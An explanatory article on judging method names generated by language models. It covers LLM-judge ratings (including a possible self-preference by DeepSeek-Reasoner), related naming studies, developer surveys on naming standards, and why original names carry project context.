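DeepSeek-Reasoner ranked the six sources of names in the same order as people did, except that it swapped one neighbouring pair in each language. In Python, the swap favoured its own names, which it rated 4.10, compared with 3.80 for GPT-4o mini's. People rated DeepSeek-Reasoner's names 4.03 and GPT-4o mini's 4.13.

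One swap on 50 methods is weak evidence of bias, but the same pattern appeared in a larger sample that only the judges graded. Liu and colleagues tested two ways of prompting the models in two languages, which gives four comparisons between DeepSeek-Reasoner's names and GPT-4o mini's. DeepSeek-Reasoner rated its own names higher in three of them, while the other four judges rated GPT-4o mini's higher in every one.

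DeepSeek may favour its own names without recognising its own style. If it misreads a method, it may choose a wrong name and later approve it after making the same mistake again. Without human ratings for the larger sample, we also can't rule out that DeepSeek is right and the other judges are wrong. Either way, a comparison that includes DeepSeek's names shouldn't rely on DeepSeek alone as the judge. Crupi and colleagues found no significant self-preference when GPT-4 Turbo graded comments, so self-preference has to be checked for each judge and task.

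Liu and colleagues relied only on the judges for the rest of their study. They tested whether a model names a method better if it first summarises the code in a sentence and then works only from that summary. Average grades rose by 0.08 to 0.32 for four of the models and fell slightly for GPT-4o mini.

Some individual grades reflect differences in meaning that F-score misses. For a Python function that builds and returns a value for an APE audio tag, Qwen-Coder suggested `create_ape_value` without a summary and `process_ape_value` with one. The DeepSeek judge gave the precise `create_ape_value` a 5 and the vague `process_ape_value` a 2. If either name were the reference, the other would have an F-score of 0.67.

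Another, more doubtful case is a method that turns an array of bytes into an array of objects of specified types. All five judges preferred `convertByteArrayToDataTypeArray` to `convertByteArrayToObjectArray`, and Liu and colleagues count the second name as an error. But the method returns an array of objects, and "data type array" could suggest an array of types. The judges may have preferred the first name because it sounded more specific.

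Liu and colleagues then improved the prompts and tested them on 423 cases in which the summary hadn't clearly helped. The grades rose, but the team had chosen many of these cases because the earlier names had scored badly, so a second attempt would probably have scored better on average even if the method hadn't improved.

### What the ratings rewarded

The comparison wasn't quite fair to the original programmers. The models' prompt and the raters' instructions both described a good name as one that reflects the method's main function, is concise but descriptive, and avoids generic terms. The programmers had named the methods for their own projects, possibly with other priorities.

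The instructions penalise unnecessary words, so a longer name wasn't automatically rated higher. But raters who see a method in isolation can't easily tell which words are unnecessary. A method called `add` looks vague on its own, although its purpose may be obvious in a class called `ShoppingBasket`. `addItemToShoppingBasket` would look better in the survey but be tedious to read in the program.

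The sample is also small, and Liu and colleagues don't report how well the six raters agreed. GPT-4o mini's names scored more than 0.8 higher than the originals in both languages, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. Qwen's Java names scored only 0.17 higher.

Other evidence supports the finding that existing names can be poor. Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to understand six methods from production software, with the variable names either left as they were or replaced by single letters. For three of the methods, the original names made no significant difference, which they attribute to poor or even misleading names. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the study tested variable names rather than method names, but programmers choose both in much the same way.

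However, longer names aren't reliably better. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) found that asking people for longer and more detailed names didn't produce better ones, but having them follow a model of how developers construct names did. It also confirmed that two developers seldom choose the same name for the same thing, so an F-score based on one developer's choice would penalise most other developers' names too.

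Testing how people use names would avoid some of the problems with ratings. Daka, Rojas and Fraser (2017), in *Generating Unit Tests with Descriptive Names*, asked 47 participants to match automated tests to the code they belonged to. Participants were faster and more accurate with program-generated names than with names written by people, even though they considered the two kinds equally descriptive. The program was designed to make its names easy to tell apart, which helps with matching but may matter less when someone reads a single method.

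### What developers want from a name

Alsuhaibani, Newman and colleagues (2021), in *On the Naming of Methods*, collected ten naming standards from books, research and coding guidelines, and asked professional developers whether they agreed with each one. About 70% of the 1,162 responses they analysed came from people with more than ten years' experience. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed with nine of the standards, and what a reader would need in order to check each one.

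| Standard | Agreed | Needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a standard naming style consistently | 99% | other names in the project |
| Use dictionary words or familiar domain terms | 97% | the project's vocabulary |
| Use full words instead of single letters | 97% | the name |
| Use only well-known acronyms | 96% | the project's vocabulary |
| Use only well-known abbreviations | 93% | the project's vocabulary |
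| Don't add a prefix or suffix taken from the system | 89% | names of the system's parts |
| Avoid slang and idioms | 89% | the name |
| Include a verb or verb phrase | 85% | the name and the code |
| Make multi-word names grammatical | 79% | the name |

The tenth standard was a maximum length. The median limit was five words, and 81% of respondents chose between three and seven. Some made an exception for tests, whose names may have to describe a whole scenario.

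The survey answers barely varied with developers' years of experience or choice of programming language. But general advice, such as using familiar abbreviations, is easy to agree with. The survey doesn't show which of two conflicting standards developers would give up, or whether names that follow the standards help anyone understand code.

In written comments, several respondents wrote that prefixes such as "get" and "is" were no longer useful, and that they preferred `length` to `getLength` and `empty` to `isEmpty`. A tool that followed their advice would suggest `empty` for the method in the first section and get an F-score of 0.67, lower than the score for `isNotEmpty`.

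Others advised against repeating the class name or the names of a method's inputs, as in `saveFirstName(firstName)`, and against confusingly similar names in one class, such as `find` and `search`. The raters in the study by Liu and colleagues could tell whether a name described the code, but they couldn't apply most of this advice because they saw only the method, not the rest of the class.

### Why the original name still deserves some weight

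The person who named a method usually knew the rest of the program. A rater who finds the original name vague may have missed the reason for it, so changing the name can be a mistake even when the new one describes the code well.

In one code review that Kim and colleagues collected, a reviewer objected to `getRealmRef` because other methods in its class followed the pattern `name()` instead of `getName()`. The reviewer was happy with either pattern but wanted the class to be consistent, and the name became `realmRef`. Someone who saw only this method might well prefer `getRealmRef` because it begins with a verb.

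Language models may show the same preference. *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names* (2025) tested four models on 496 names from scientific software, and all four favoured names that begin with a verb. However, Gemini kept most of the original names, while LLaMA changed names much more aggressively.

Experiments with naming tools also show that original names contain information from outside the method. *Learning to Recommend Method Names with Global Context* tested its GTNM model on projects not used in training. Giving the model related code from other files in the project raised its F-score from 65.9 to 72.1 and its exact matches from 49.7% to 60.7%. The improvement doesn't prove that the original names were good, since a project's developers can follow a bad convention as consistently as a good one.

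In the same study, eight Java developers compared 200 of GTNM's names with originals that differed from them. The researchers attributed 43.6% of the differences to synonyms and 19.4% to extra detail in the generated name. In one case, the programmer had written `add` and GTNM suggested "add path if not exists", which has an F-score of 0.33. The longer name makes it clear that the method leaves existing paths alone. But the method's first input is already called `path`, so some of the survey's respondents would consider that word redundant. `addIfNotExists` might satisfy both them and readers who want the extra detail, but its F-score is still only 0.4.

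People who know a project may also favour descriptive names. The reviewed names in the collection by Kim and colleagues are nearly twice as long as those in the older test set. The two sets contain different methods, so this doesn't show that reviewers made names longer, but it suggests that seeing methods in isolation isn't the only reason the raters prefer detailed names.

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compared names in public GitHub repositories created between 2015 and September 2025. Repositories whose change histories mentioned tools such as ChatGPT or Claude tended to have longer names. Naming styles had also become more alike in recent repositories, with marked shifts around 2023 and 2024 in several programming languages. The study can't show that language models caused either pattern, and a mention of a tool doesn't prove that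 it wrote the code. But if models did write many of the newer names, a test set built from recent code would partly measure how closely one model's names resemble another's.

In five of the six programming languages that Tamura and Tsugawa studied, repositories had more similar naming styles if their owners were closer in a network linking people who had worked on the same projects. This was still true of the most recent repositories, so a name that suits one group's code may look out of place in another's.

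Raters could take a project's naming habits into account if researchers showed them the rest of the class and a few calls to the method. They could then give separate scores for how accurately a name describes the method and how well it fits the project. The original name would be evidence of fit, and stronger evidence in a project that enforces its naming conventions. But about 60% of the developers surveyed by Alsuhaibani and colleagues said that their workplace had no naming standards or didn't apply them strictly.
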